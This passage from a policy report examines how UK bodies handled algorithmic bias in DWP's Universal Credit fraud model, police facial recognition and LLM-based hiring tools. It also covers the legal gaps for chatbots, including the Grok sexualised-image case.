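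DWP judged fairness by whether two numbers moved in the same direction: how often the model flagged a group, and how often those flags were correct. It therefore called the result for couples a "good" outcome, because the model flagged them less often and its flags on them were less often correct. But a flag on a couple was correct only about a quarter as often as a flag on a single person. If more than about a fifth of the flags on single people were correct, couples were wrongly flagged more often than single people, even though the model flagged them less often overall. Readers can't check whether this happened, because the tables give ratios rather than rates.

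DWP acknowledged that the results for older claimants and non-UK nationals needed attention, and said it would retrain the model. It still concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination.

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because age was the only one of the nine protected characteristics that DWP could test. Claimants can choose whether to answer questions about characteristics such as ethnicity and sex, and DWP doesn't analyse the answers unless at least 70% of the relevant group respond. Too few of the flagged claimants had responded. The rule is reasonable, since people who skip such questions may differ from those who answer, but DWP had no result for race and so couldn't know whether to be concerned. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reported that Amnesty International told MPs DWP may have built systems that are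 "untestable for discrimination".

DWP also wrote that nationality is not a protected characteristic. This is misleading, because the Equality Act protects race and defines race to include nationality.

### Whether the DWP employee protects claimants

DWP called the human decision the "ultimate safeguard". This safeguard is better designed than many, because employees don't know the model's score and so can't simply defer to it. The delay for honest claimants is also usually short, with a median of one day for flagged requests that an employee approved. Some people will have waited longer, though, and even a day matters to someone with no money for food.

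DWP's measure of success was weak because it counted a flag as correct whenever an employee declined the request. If an employee wrongly turned down an honest claimant, DWP counted that mistake as fraud the model had caught. DWP also trained the model on the outcomes of past requests, so any prejudice in employees' earlier decisions could have shaped both the model and the test. A fairer test would have independent reviewers re-examine a sample of refusals.

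DWP's transparency record of December 2025 still relies on the 2024–25 figures and gives no results from a retrained model. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reported that DWP had also found disparities in several pilot models and had gone to court to keep details of the main model's data risks secret. The IMA (2026), a public body that protects EU citizens' rights in the UK, asked DWP for assurance that it had safeguards against bias, after hearing that some groups were more likely than others to have their benefit suspended.

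### How a face-match threshold works

Police use two main kinds of facial recognition. In live use, cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. POST, a parliamentary research office, counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using it in March 2026. In retrospective searches, which are much more widespread, officers compare a still image of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop camera or a doorbell, with photographs of people police have previously detained. The Police National Database holds about 19 million of these photographs, and police run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

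The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score. The threshold is the lowest score that counts as a possible match. If police raise it, the search returns fewer innocent people but misses more of the people they are looking for.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the database's algorithm for the Home Office. It used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and about 180,000 police custody images, divided equally by sex and between Asian, Black and white people. In some searches the volunteer was in the database. In the others NPL had left the volunteer out, so anyone the software returned was a false match. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the share of these searches that returned at least one wrong person:

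| Person in the search image | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

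Suppose police run 1,000 searches for white women and 1,000 for Black women at a threshold of 0.80, and none of these women is in the database. At NPL's rates, 1 search for a white woman and 99 searches for Black women would return someone. If each returns one person, officers have to rule out 1 innocent person in the first group and 99 in the second. If they then spot nine in ten errors, about 10 people in the second group still come under suspicion, and probably nobody in the first. Careful checking reduces the numbers but does not remove the gap between the groups.

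A false match harms someone already in the database, whom police may now treat as a suspect. That person is usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the unknown person in the search image.

The exact ratio of 99 to 1 is unreliable, because NPL tested only 60 Black women and rounded the rate for white women to 0.1%, but the gap is too large to be chance. Real searches are probably less accurate than NPL's tests, which used mostly sharp images and a database about a hundredth the size of the real one, since a bigger database contains more lookalikes.

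The results also depend on whom the police search for. NPL recalculated them at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that the people in the search images had the same demographic mix as people arrested nationally, who are mostly men. Black women's share of the top-ranked false matches then fell from 37% to 9%. NPL concluded that the choice of search images can matter more than bias in the algorithm. But Black women made up only about 1% of those arrested, so they would still have been heavily over-represented.

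### Who knew about the police algorithm

Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from NPL's work for the Home Office that the bias affected women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias.

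The council reversed that order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Its documents show that the share of searches producing a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

It's unclear how many useful leads the police lost. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the share of correct matches only from 99% to 92%, which suggests that many of the lost leads were wrong. But poor images from street cameras produce lower scores even when the match is right, so forces may also have lost many real suspects. They could have found out by checking a sample of the lost leads, but no such check has been published.

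The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold police were using. But the Home Office wrote that, at the police's setting, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In NPL's results, the algorithm reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups are large.

The Home Office published the test on 4 December 2025. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given that her office had been talking regularly to the Home Office and the police. For more than a year, officials had kept the finding from the regulator best placed to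 act on it.

By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. That is only mildly reassuring, because nobody knows how many people they questioned after a false match.

### The Home Office's response

The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. It was due to come into use in 2026, but the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says forces can introduce it from 2027. Updating the old software may have been a quicker remedy. Police were running version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and the software's maker, Cognitec, told the trade press that later versions had much less bias (Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). NPL did not test that claim.

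Ministers now describe the Idemia algorithm as "without bias". The Home Office's earlier *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test was more careful. It said that the algorithm shows no significant variation between groups at some settings, and that the police can change the settings as a matter of operational policy. The police could therefore lower the threshold again, as they did in 2024. Error rates can also differ between groups even when a test finds "no significant variation". NPL found no significant variation in the old algorithm's false matches at 0.85, although it returned a wrong person in 1.2% of searches for Black women and in none for white women.

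Like DWP, the Home Office relied on human checks. It said that a trained operator and an investigating officer review every possible match, and that officers always look for other evidence. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine how these checks work in practice. The inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, and that some had not made enough further enquiries before acting. Over-reliance on a match had led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Police had also kept custody images they should have deleted, so a search could return someone who should no longer have been in the database.

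A week earlier, on 4 November, the government had announced plans for a law under which police could use only technology that had passed independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog would monitor forces and, in extreme cases, could ask a court to stop them using a system. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies that use facial recognition and similar technologies. DWP's model processes claim forms rather than faces, so the law presumably wouldn't cover it.

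William Webster, the independent commissioner for police biometrics, responded on 17 November, when the government had not yet introduced the bill. He welcomed the plan but asked who would decide whether a particular technology was acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026)).

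### What the law already required

DWP and the police must follow the public sector equality duty. This duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity whenever they carry out their functions. It governs how they make decisions, so a body that knows its system disadvantages a group can keep using it without breaching the duty if it has properly considered the effect. The body may still break the Act's separate rules against discrimination.

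The public sector equality duty requires a public body to find out how its policies affect different groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in the Bridges case that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force had never taken reasonable steps to check whether its live facial recognition software was biased by race or sex.

By that standard the police were in a better position over their database, because the Home Office had commissioned a test. It is less clear whether police chiefs gave the results enough weight when they lowered the threshold. Their documents recorded both the effect on bias and the loss of leads, which may be enough to satisfy the duty. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, thought convenience was a weak argument and unlikely to survive legal scrutiny. DWP's position looks weaker on race and sex, because it accepted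 a low response rate when it could have surveyed a sample of claimants.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a government template for telling the public what an algorithm does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses, how people review its output, and what risks officials have considered. Ministers made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024. Late that year, the register listed nine tools, although public bodies were using at least 55, and no Whitehall department had filed a record. Kyle admitted that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" about algorithms. About three months later, he removed bias from the Institute's focus.

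DWP published its record for this model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, on 16 December 2025. It withheld how many requests the model scores, how the model is built, what data it was trained on and how representative those data are, citing an exemption meant to protect law enforcement. Some secrecy makes sense because fraudsters could exploit a list of the features that trigger a flag, but it is harder to see how they could exploit a statement about whether the training data under-represent some group.

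The compulsory rule does not cover police forces. It requires departments to describe their systems, but not to test them for bias or fix any bias they find.

The power to order a change lay mainly with the organisations that wanted to use the systems. DWP could retrain or withdraw its model. The police chiefs' council could set the threshold, and a single force could stop using a system, as Essex Police did when it paused live facial recognition over possible bias (ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026)). Outside bodies could also act, but they needed to know about the problem first. A court could find a breach of the equality duty, the Equality and Human Rights Commission could enforce that duty, and the ICO could act under data protection law.

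### What a public testing body could have added

The Institute would probably not have tested either system, even under its 2023 remit. It chose models by their computing power and public reach, and a fraud classifier used inside one department and a face-matching program for police would have ranked low on both.

Critics of the renaming were right that biased public systems do harm, but these two cases are poor evidence that Kyle's decision left people less protected. Police chiefs learned of the face-matching bias in September 2024 and DWP's analysis became public that winter, while bias was still officially part of the Institute's work. Neither DWP nor the Home Office is known to have asked the Institute for help.

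These cases are better evidence that the country needs some kind of public tester. DWP wrote that there were few precedents for its analysis and chose its own measure of fairness, which let it count the result for couples as good. An outside body could have set the measure in advance and required DWP to report the rate of wrongful flags for each group. It could also have used the method of the Institute's career-advice test, submitting the same invented claim twice with only the claimant's age or nationality changed to see whether the score moves. This requires no personal data from claimants. It wouldn't detect every kind of racial bias, since the model may pick up ethnicity indirectly from other details, but a confidential survey of a few thousand claimants could help detect what it misses.

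NPL tested the police face-matching algorithm but not the officers who review its results. A tester could give trained officers lists of faces that contain no correct match and measure how often they choose one anyway, and whether they do so more often for Black faces. The Institute has staff who run experiments on how people respond to AI, so this test would suit its expertise better than a test of the face-matching software.

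NPL was working for the Home Office, which decided when to publish the results. An independent body with its own duty to publish could have told the ICO in 2024. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a policy paper for the digital rights charity Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) proposed regular audits of government AI that could also supply expert evidence to courts, which would help wrongly flagged claimants bring a case. He also wanted an independent authority with enforcement powers, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a new AI regulator too.

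The police case shows why testing alone may not be enough. NPL found the bias, and police chiefs responded correctly at first, but they reversed their decision under pressure from forces that wanted more leads. That reversal would probably have been harder if the public had already seen the results.

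## Bias in hiring tools built on language models

The language models that now rank job applicants are the kind of AI the Institute was set up to study, unlike benefit fraud models and police face matching, which were outside its usual work. Many employers' screening tools may rely on the same general-purpose model, so a single bias can affect applicants across the labour market. Estimates of how many employers use such tools are rough. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites a survey in which 62% of UK companies used AI for hiring, while Sophie Carr, the consultant who worked on the government-funded CV project, puts the share of companies at 86%. Both figures may include firms that use AI only to write job adverts.

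### The CV-screening experiment

Coefficient Systems, a software company, ran the recruitment project in the Fairness Innovation Challenge with Carr's firm, Bays Consulting. Like the Institute's career-advice test, it changed one detail about a person and checked whether the model's answer changed too:

1. The team chose four jobs: HR business partner, senior software engineer, retail manager and financial analyst.
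2. It used a language model to write eight nearly identical CVs for each job.
3. It gave each CV a different name, drawn from names typical of four ethnic groups.
4. It asked nine language models to rank the eight CVs, and repeated this 200 times for each job and model.

That makes 7,200 rankings. If a model ignored names, each group would come top about equally often.

DSIT reported that the models showed racial and gender bias, which could favour different groups for different jobs. One model favoured Black candidates and women as HR business partners, and Asian candidates and men as software engineers. Averaging that model's results across the two jobs might have hidden its gender bias.

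DSIT didn't name the models or publish the size of any difference, so readers can't tell whether these preferences would lose many people an interview. It also mentions 1,268 invented names in one passage but 768 CVs, each with its own name, in another, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. Both numbers could be right if the team created more names than it used, and 768 is 24 sets of the 32 CVs that four jobs require. The team published its broader findings in a series, *Fairness Tales*, and released a free toolkit, Fairground, that developers can use to test their own CV software.

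The team also reviewed commercial screening products. Many vendors claim their tools reduce human prejudice, but the team found that outsiders often can't inspect how a product reaches its decisions. Without an explanation, a rejected applicant would struggle to challenge the decision.

### Race, sex and age in newer models

Larger studies since then suggest that developers have changed the direction of racial bias without removing it. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applicants for entry-level jobs in the United States. The applicants in each pair differed only in name, and the model decided whether to offer each a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose applicants with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White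 names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and most favoured women over men. One of the newest, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

That last result is encouraging, but Gao and colleagues averaged across many jobs. Coefficient's experiment showed that a model can favour women for one job and men for another, and those preferences could cancel out in an average.

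Bone and colleagues found a more consistent bias against older applicants. They tested ten openly available models from different developers, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, trained further to be useful to people. The models chose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers changed one applicant's name to signal race and sex, and the graduation date to signal age. Every post-trained model chose older applicants less often than younger ones, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points.

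They also measured the share of applicants who lost out with at least nine of the ten models, which was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones. If each decision had been a coin toss, it would have been about 1%. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about skills and experience, which is partly what employers want. But with the post-trained models, the share was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. This is probably the kind of harm the government had in mind in 2023 when it listed "systemic discrimination" among the Institute's subjects.

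These models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and they read short profiles based on American data, so the rates could differ for British employers using frontier models.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined 4 million real job applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. Of the applications from Black people, 25.87% went to positions where the outcomes put Black applicants at a disadvantage large enough to count as "adverse impact" under US standards. The figure for Asian applicants was 14.74%. This is better evidence of what applicants experience than any test with invented CVs, but it's weaker evidence of the cause, because real applicants also differ in their qualifications. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* adds that the applications went to 150 employers in 11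 sectors, so the problem was not confined to one company.

Some employers use a model only to summarise CVs and leave the ranking to a person or another model. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly a million such summaries. The facts stayed largely the same when the applicant's name was changed, but the praise and criticism sometimes varied, mostly in extreme cases. The researchers warned that conventional fairness audits might miss this variation.

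### The disparate impact ratio

Coefficient's team compared the nine models using the disparate impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by another's. A ratio of 1 means that the two groups did equally well. These invented figures show how it works:

| Illustrative case | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 200 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 10 points | 0.75 |
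| B | 96 of 200 (48%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 2 points | 0.96 |
| C | 6 of 200 (3%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 2 points | 0.60 |

US regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. Cases A and C fail it and case B passes. But B and C have the same 2-point gap, and the result in C depends on only a few people, so it could easily be chance. If the employer in case C compared rejection rates instead, it would divide 97% by 95% and get 1.02, which looks almost perfectly fair.

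British law has no such threshold. The Equality Act forbids direct discrimination, or treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A single applicant can bring a claim, and employers generally can't justify direct discrimination by race or sex, though they sometimes can by age. If a model ranks the same CV lower under a different name, a tribunal might well find direct discrimination, even if the employer's overall ratio is 0.96.

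The Act also forbids indirect discrimination, where an employer applies the same rule to everyone but the rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A low ratio can help prove the disadvantage, but the tribunal must still decide which applicants to compare, and the employer can defend the rule as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. For example, a haulage company that requires drivers to have a lorry licence will probably reject a larger share of women than men, and its ratio may be very low, but it can defend the rule because its drivers need the licence to drive lorries legally.

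### Employers, vendors and model developers

A rejected applicant's claim is normally against the employer. DSIT told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in written evidence that "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs". Narayan confirmed this in February 2026 and said that equality law covers private employers too. An employer can be liable for discrimination it didn't intend, and it can't escape liability just because another company built the tool.

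Developers are harder to hold liable than employers under the Equality Act, which covers people who knowingly help an employer to discriminate, agents acting for an employer, and firms that provide recruitment services. A company that sells a dedicated screening tool might fall into one of these groups, but the developer of the general-purpose model inside the tool probably wouldn't, because it may not know which employers are using its model.

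Some American applicants are suing the vendor instead. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large employers use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. The judge hasn't decided whether Workday discriminated. The ruling doesn't bind British courts, but British claimants could try a similar argument.

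The best-known British case concerned work through an app rather than hiring. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, lost access to Uber Eats after its facial checks failed to recognise him. The software came from Microsoft, but he brought his claim against Uber Eats, with funding from the Equality and Human Rights Commission and a trade union. The company settled in 2024, so the tribunal never ruled on whether the checks were discriminatory.

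Louise Hooper, a barrister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025 that liability should fall on companies throughout the supply chain. She thought it wrong for deployers to bear risks that developers had created and hadn't properly explained. Her argument is persuasive for a small employer, which can't examine a large company's model or negotiate much of the contract, but less so for an employer that wrote its own biased instructions to the model. A fair rule would probably make each company responsible for what it could have tested and changed.

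### What the Information Commissioner found

The ICO has done the most detailed official work on hiring tools in the UK. It audited several developers and vendors, with their consent, between August 2023 and May 2024, and published the results that November, three months before Kyle renamed the Institute. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes tools that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Other tools guessed candidates' sex or ethnicity from their names, often without a lawful basis or the candidates' knowledge. Some vendors had not tested their tools' accuracy properly, and some had tried to make recruiters responsible for all compliance with data protection law.

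The auditors made 296 recommendations. The companies fully accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the rest, and the ICO (2024) said it had confirmed that they made the changes. That's a good result for voluntary audits, though the companies that agreed to them were probably not the worst. The ICO left generative AI out of the audits, so they provide little evidence about tools built on language models.

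The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) concluded that a vendor is a "controller", with its own duties under data protection law, if it uses applicants' data to improve a central model that it offers to every recruiter. The ICO can therefore act directly against some companies that an applicant would struggle to sue under the Equality Act.

The ICO then turned to employers, more than 30 of which spoke to it voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably letting software make some decisions alone, without the safeguards the law requires. One employer used a chat-based assessment that rated candidates red, amber or green, but there was no evidence that it regularly checked the ratings for bias. It also did not track how often recruiters offered jobs to candidates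 rated red. Other employers reviewed their tools for bias every month.

The ICO stressed that this was "not an audit or investigation". It can fine companies up to £17.5 million or 4% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but here it published its expectations and asked employers to meet them. That approach probably made employers more candid, but it doesn't help applicants their software had already rejected.

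### The data law of 2025

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect people, such as rejecting a job application. The old law prohibited these decisions, with narrow exceptions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new law generally allows them if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and ask for a human to intervene. These rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

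Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that stricter rules still apply to "special category" data, which includes ethnicity and health. But age and sex aren't in that category, and a name usually counts as data about ethnicity only if someone uses it to infer ethnicity. The models in these studies reacted to names and graduation dates. A tool with the same biases could therefore often operate under the looser rules, although the Equality Act would still apply to its decisions.

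Hooper told MPs and peers that campaigners thought the Act had weakened existing protections. Narayan denied that it had removed any rights, and said people could still contest a decision and ask for human intervention. In law, Hooper has the better argument, because an employer used to need an exception before it could automate a rejection, whereas now the applicant has to object afterwards. In practice, applicants may have lost less. The ICO gathered its evidence from employers while the stricter law still applied, and many of them were apparently already automating decisions without proper safeguards. Narayan accepted that much depends on how well the law is enforced.

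An employer can avoid these rules by giving a person a meaningful part in the decision. Ellen Lefley, a lawyer at the legal charity JUSTICE, told the committee that applicants then have no equivalent right to know that AI was involved. The person may also be a weak safeguard. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened CVs with help from a simulated AI that favoured certain races, and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. An applicant could therefore lose the right to an explanation because the employer used a reviewer who rarely disagrees with the software.

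The ICO consulted on new guidance about automated decisions and profiling until 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* reports that ministers have also laid regulations requiring the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### The equality commission's powers

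The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the law that applies most directly to biased hiring. It can investigate an employer it suspects of discrimination, require the employer to produce a plan to put things right and ask a court to enforce that plan. It can also fund an individual's claim, as it did for Manjang, but it can't fine anyone.

The commission made AI a priority in its strategic plan for 2022 to 2025. After the Fairness Innovation Challenge, it told DSIT that it would focus on openness about the use of AI and on challenging breaches of equality or human rights law. It did not propose to test models itself. Its budget was about £17 million a year in the early 2020s, roughly a quarter of what the Institute receives now, and had to cover every protected characteristic as well as human rights. It could perhaps afford a few important cases about hiring software, but not a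 laboratory to test each new model.

### Testing models before release

No UK public body has said that it tests general-purpose models for bias before release. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, told Narayan that none of the three regulators that had given evidence could approve or forbid a new AI product. Narayan replied that most regulators act after release, and that the government had created the ability to assess models beforehand, meaning the AI Security Institute. Kyle had told the institute not to focus on bias.

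The experiments support the argument that employers should test a tool for bias in the setting where they use it. Coefficient's results varied by job, and Gao and colleagues wrote that bias also depends on how an employer words its instructions, although they tested only one wording. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* suggests that employers ask developers for test results and run their own trials.

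But few employers have enough applicants to do this well. If a tool shortlisted 50% of one group and 47% of another, an employer would need more than 4,000 real applicants in each group to have a good chance of detecting the gap. Employers could use invented CVs instead, as the researchers did, but then thousands of them would be repeating a test that one laboratory could run for them all.

An employer also can't tell whether the people it rejects are rejected everywhere else. Bone and colleagues therefore want central regulators to use standard audits that compare bias across firms. These audits would need little computing, since the team's final run took roughly 24 hours of processor time.

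Access to a model before release matters less for testing bias than for testing weapons risks. A model that helps someone make a nerve agent could cause a catastrophe on the day it is released, while a biased hiring model does its damage over months, so a test shortly after release would still prevent most of the harm. Universities could run that test, but they have no duty to cover every important model, and a developer may find it easier to ignore a critical paper than a government laboratory it already works with.

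The Institute could have adapted its career-advice test to hiring by replacing the teenagers with job applicants. It never announced such a test, even while its remit included bias.

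## Freedom of speech, misinformation and chatbots

An applicant rejected by a biased model can at least cite an Act that forbids discrimination, but no law generally forbids a chatbot from getting a political fact wrong or refusing to write an essay against immigration. Kyle's phrase "freedom of speech" could have referred to either problem. British regulators have little power over either, because their powers mostly concern illegal material. Illegal material has also dominated the argument about chatbots since Kyle announced the exclusion.

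### What the Online Safety Act covers

The main law is the Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces. It applies to search engines and to user-to-user services, where people post things for others to see. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026) explains that these services must reduce the risk of people using them for crime and have systems for removing illegal content. They must also take proactive measures against "priority offences", which include terrorism, child sexual abuse and racially aggravated public order offences. These duties began in March 2025. Since July 2025, services that children are likely to use have also had to keep them away from some lawful material, such as posts that encourage eating disorders.

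Adults have no equivalent protection from lawful material. A post falsely claiming that a hospital has closed is usually legal, and a platform may leave it up. Two criminal offences apply to some falsehoods: knowingly sending a false message in order to cause real harm to its readers, and interfering in British affairs on behalf of a foreign state. Prosecutors would have to prove what a person knew or intended, so neither offence covers a chatbot's mistake or the many people who share a falsehood because they believe it.

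### Which chatbots fall outside the Act

Parliament designed the Act for services that connect people or help them search, and a chatbot may do neither. On 3 February 2026, Ofcom (2026) explained that a chatbot is entirely outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases for its answers, and it can't generate pornography. Even when a chatbot is inside the Act, the duties don't apply to everything it produces:

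| Use of the chatbot | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| A user posts a chatbot's illegal image on a social network | The network must reduce the risk of such posts and remove them quickly |
| A chatbot searches the web and passes on illegal material | The provider must meet the duties on search services |
| A chatbot makes a pornographic image in a private chat | The provider must check that the user is an adult |
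| A chatbot makes any other illegal image in a private chat, without searching or sharing | Nothing |
| A chatbot gives an adult a false but lawful answer about an election | Nothing |

If a chatbot makes a pornographic fake of a real woman in a private chat, the Act therefore requires the company to keep children from seeing it, but not to stop the chatbot from making it. The user may still be committing a crime under other laws.

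Narayan described the same gap on 25 February, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). He called it a "theoretical possibility" and said the Act already covered most of the risk from chatbots. That understated the problem, because Ofcom had announced three weeks earlier that the gap prevented it from investigating a real case.

### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use it as a separate service or through its account on X, Musk's social network, where it replies in public. Around the start of 2026, X users were getting the account to produce sexualised fakes of real people, including children.

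Nobody knows exactly how many of these images were illegal. Computer Weekly cited a study by the research group AI Forensics of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the material, and 81% of those images showed people who appeared to be women. Some of the images may have been lawful, since a picture of someone in a swimsuit usually is. An LBC opinion article put the total at three million sexualised images in 11 days, but gave no source.

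Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that it had taken steps to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. According to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, X also said it would block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. It limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers, which would not have stopped an abuser who was willing to pay.

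Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* reported Musk's complaint that Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship". This is a weak defence of the images, because sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already a crime, whether or not AI had made it, and creating one also became a crime on 6 February. His complaint is stronger against the most drastic penalty available, a court order blocking X in the UK, which would block a lot of lawful speech along with the fakes. Ofcom itself said it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression.

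Ofcom could investigate X because X is a user-to-user service and people were sharing the images there. The same technology could produce the same illegal images in the standalone Grok service, but Ofcom said it could not investigate their creation there. It could only consider whether xAI was checking the ages of people who used Grok to make pornography. The ICO was not limited in this way because data protection law applies whenever someone processes a real person's photograph. On 3 February it opened its own investigation into both companies, covering how they had developed Grok as well as how they used it.

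Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had reached no decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), updated on 14 October, shows that it had narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their users' ages. After X fixed the fault, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children, without deciding whether X had broken the law. The fault had little to do with the reports about Grok that had started the investigation. Ofcom was still gathering evidence on those reports and had not issued the provisional notice that must come before a fine.

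The delay has some justification. Ofcom has to let X respond to any provisional findings, and a rushed decision might not survive an appeal. X also changed Grok within days of Ofcom's first contact, although the public outcry may have influenced that change as much as the regulator did. But if Ofcom takes most of a year to decide whether a company broke the law, other companies learn little from the case while designing their own products.

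The exclusion of "freedom of speech" from the Institute's remit probably made no difference in the Grok case. Part of the problem fell within the new remit, as work for the criminal misuse team. A tester could have found the fault before release by asking Grok to undress a clothed adult volunteer in a photograph. The Institute could then have warned xAI, but could not have forced it to fix the fault. Testing the model alone might also have missed why the incident grew so large. Anyone on X could summon the chatbot under a stranger's photograph and have it post the result in public.

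### The power to regulate chatbots

On 16 February the government promised to bring chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). Ministers used the Crime and Policing Bill, which was then before Parliament, to give themselves a power to create those duties later.

Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, wanted Parliament to act at once. De Wolfe reported that in March the Lords voted by 203 to 148 for her amendment making it a crime to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism, or one that nobody has assessed for that risk. The amendment's wording, given in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), also covered content that "threatens national security" or "encourages activity which threatens public safety". That might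 have included a chatbot summarising leaked documents or urging people to join a rowdy protest. A company facing prosecution would probably have made its chatbot refuse anything similar, so the amendment could have suppressed much lawful speech.

The government resisted. On 14 April a minister told MPs that the new power would "remove any ambiguity" about services like Grok and allow time to consult experts, and offered a progress report by the end of the year. When the bill returned to the Lords, Kidron called this "process, not action". Another peer objected that ministers were taking a "sweeping, open-ended" power to change an Act of Parliament by regulation. Parallel Parliament records all three statements. Both complaints are fair, but Kidron's amendment was also sweeping, and it would have taken effect before anyone had worked out which chatbots it covered.

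The government's version became law on 29 April. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State amend almost any part of the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI to commit priority offences. Ministers could give chatbot companies the same duties as social networks and let Ofcom fine them. But the power covers only crime, so ministers could not use it to regulate a false but lawful answer, or a chatbot that gradually makes a lonely user dependent on it. The LBC article criticised the plan on this last point, arguing that it ignored the products' harmful design.

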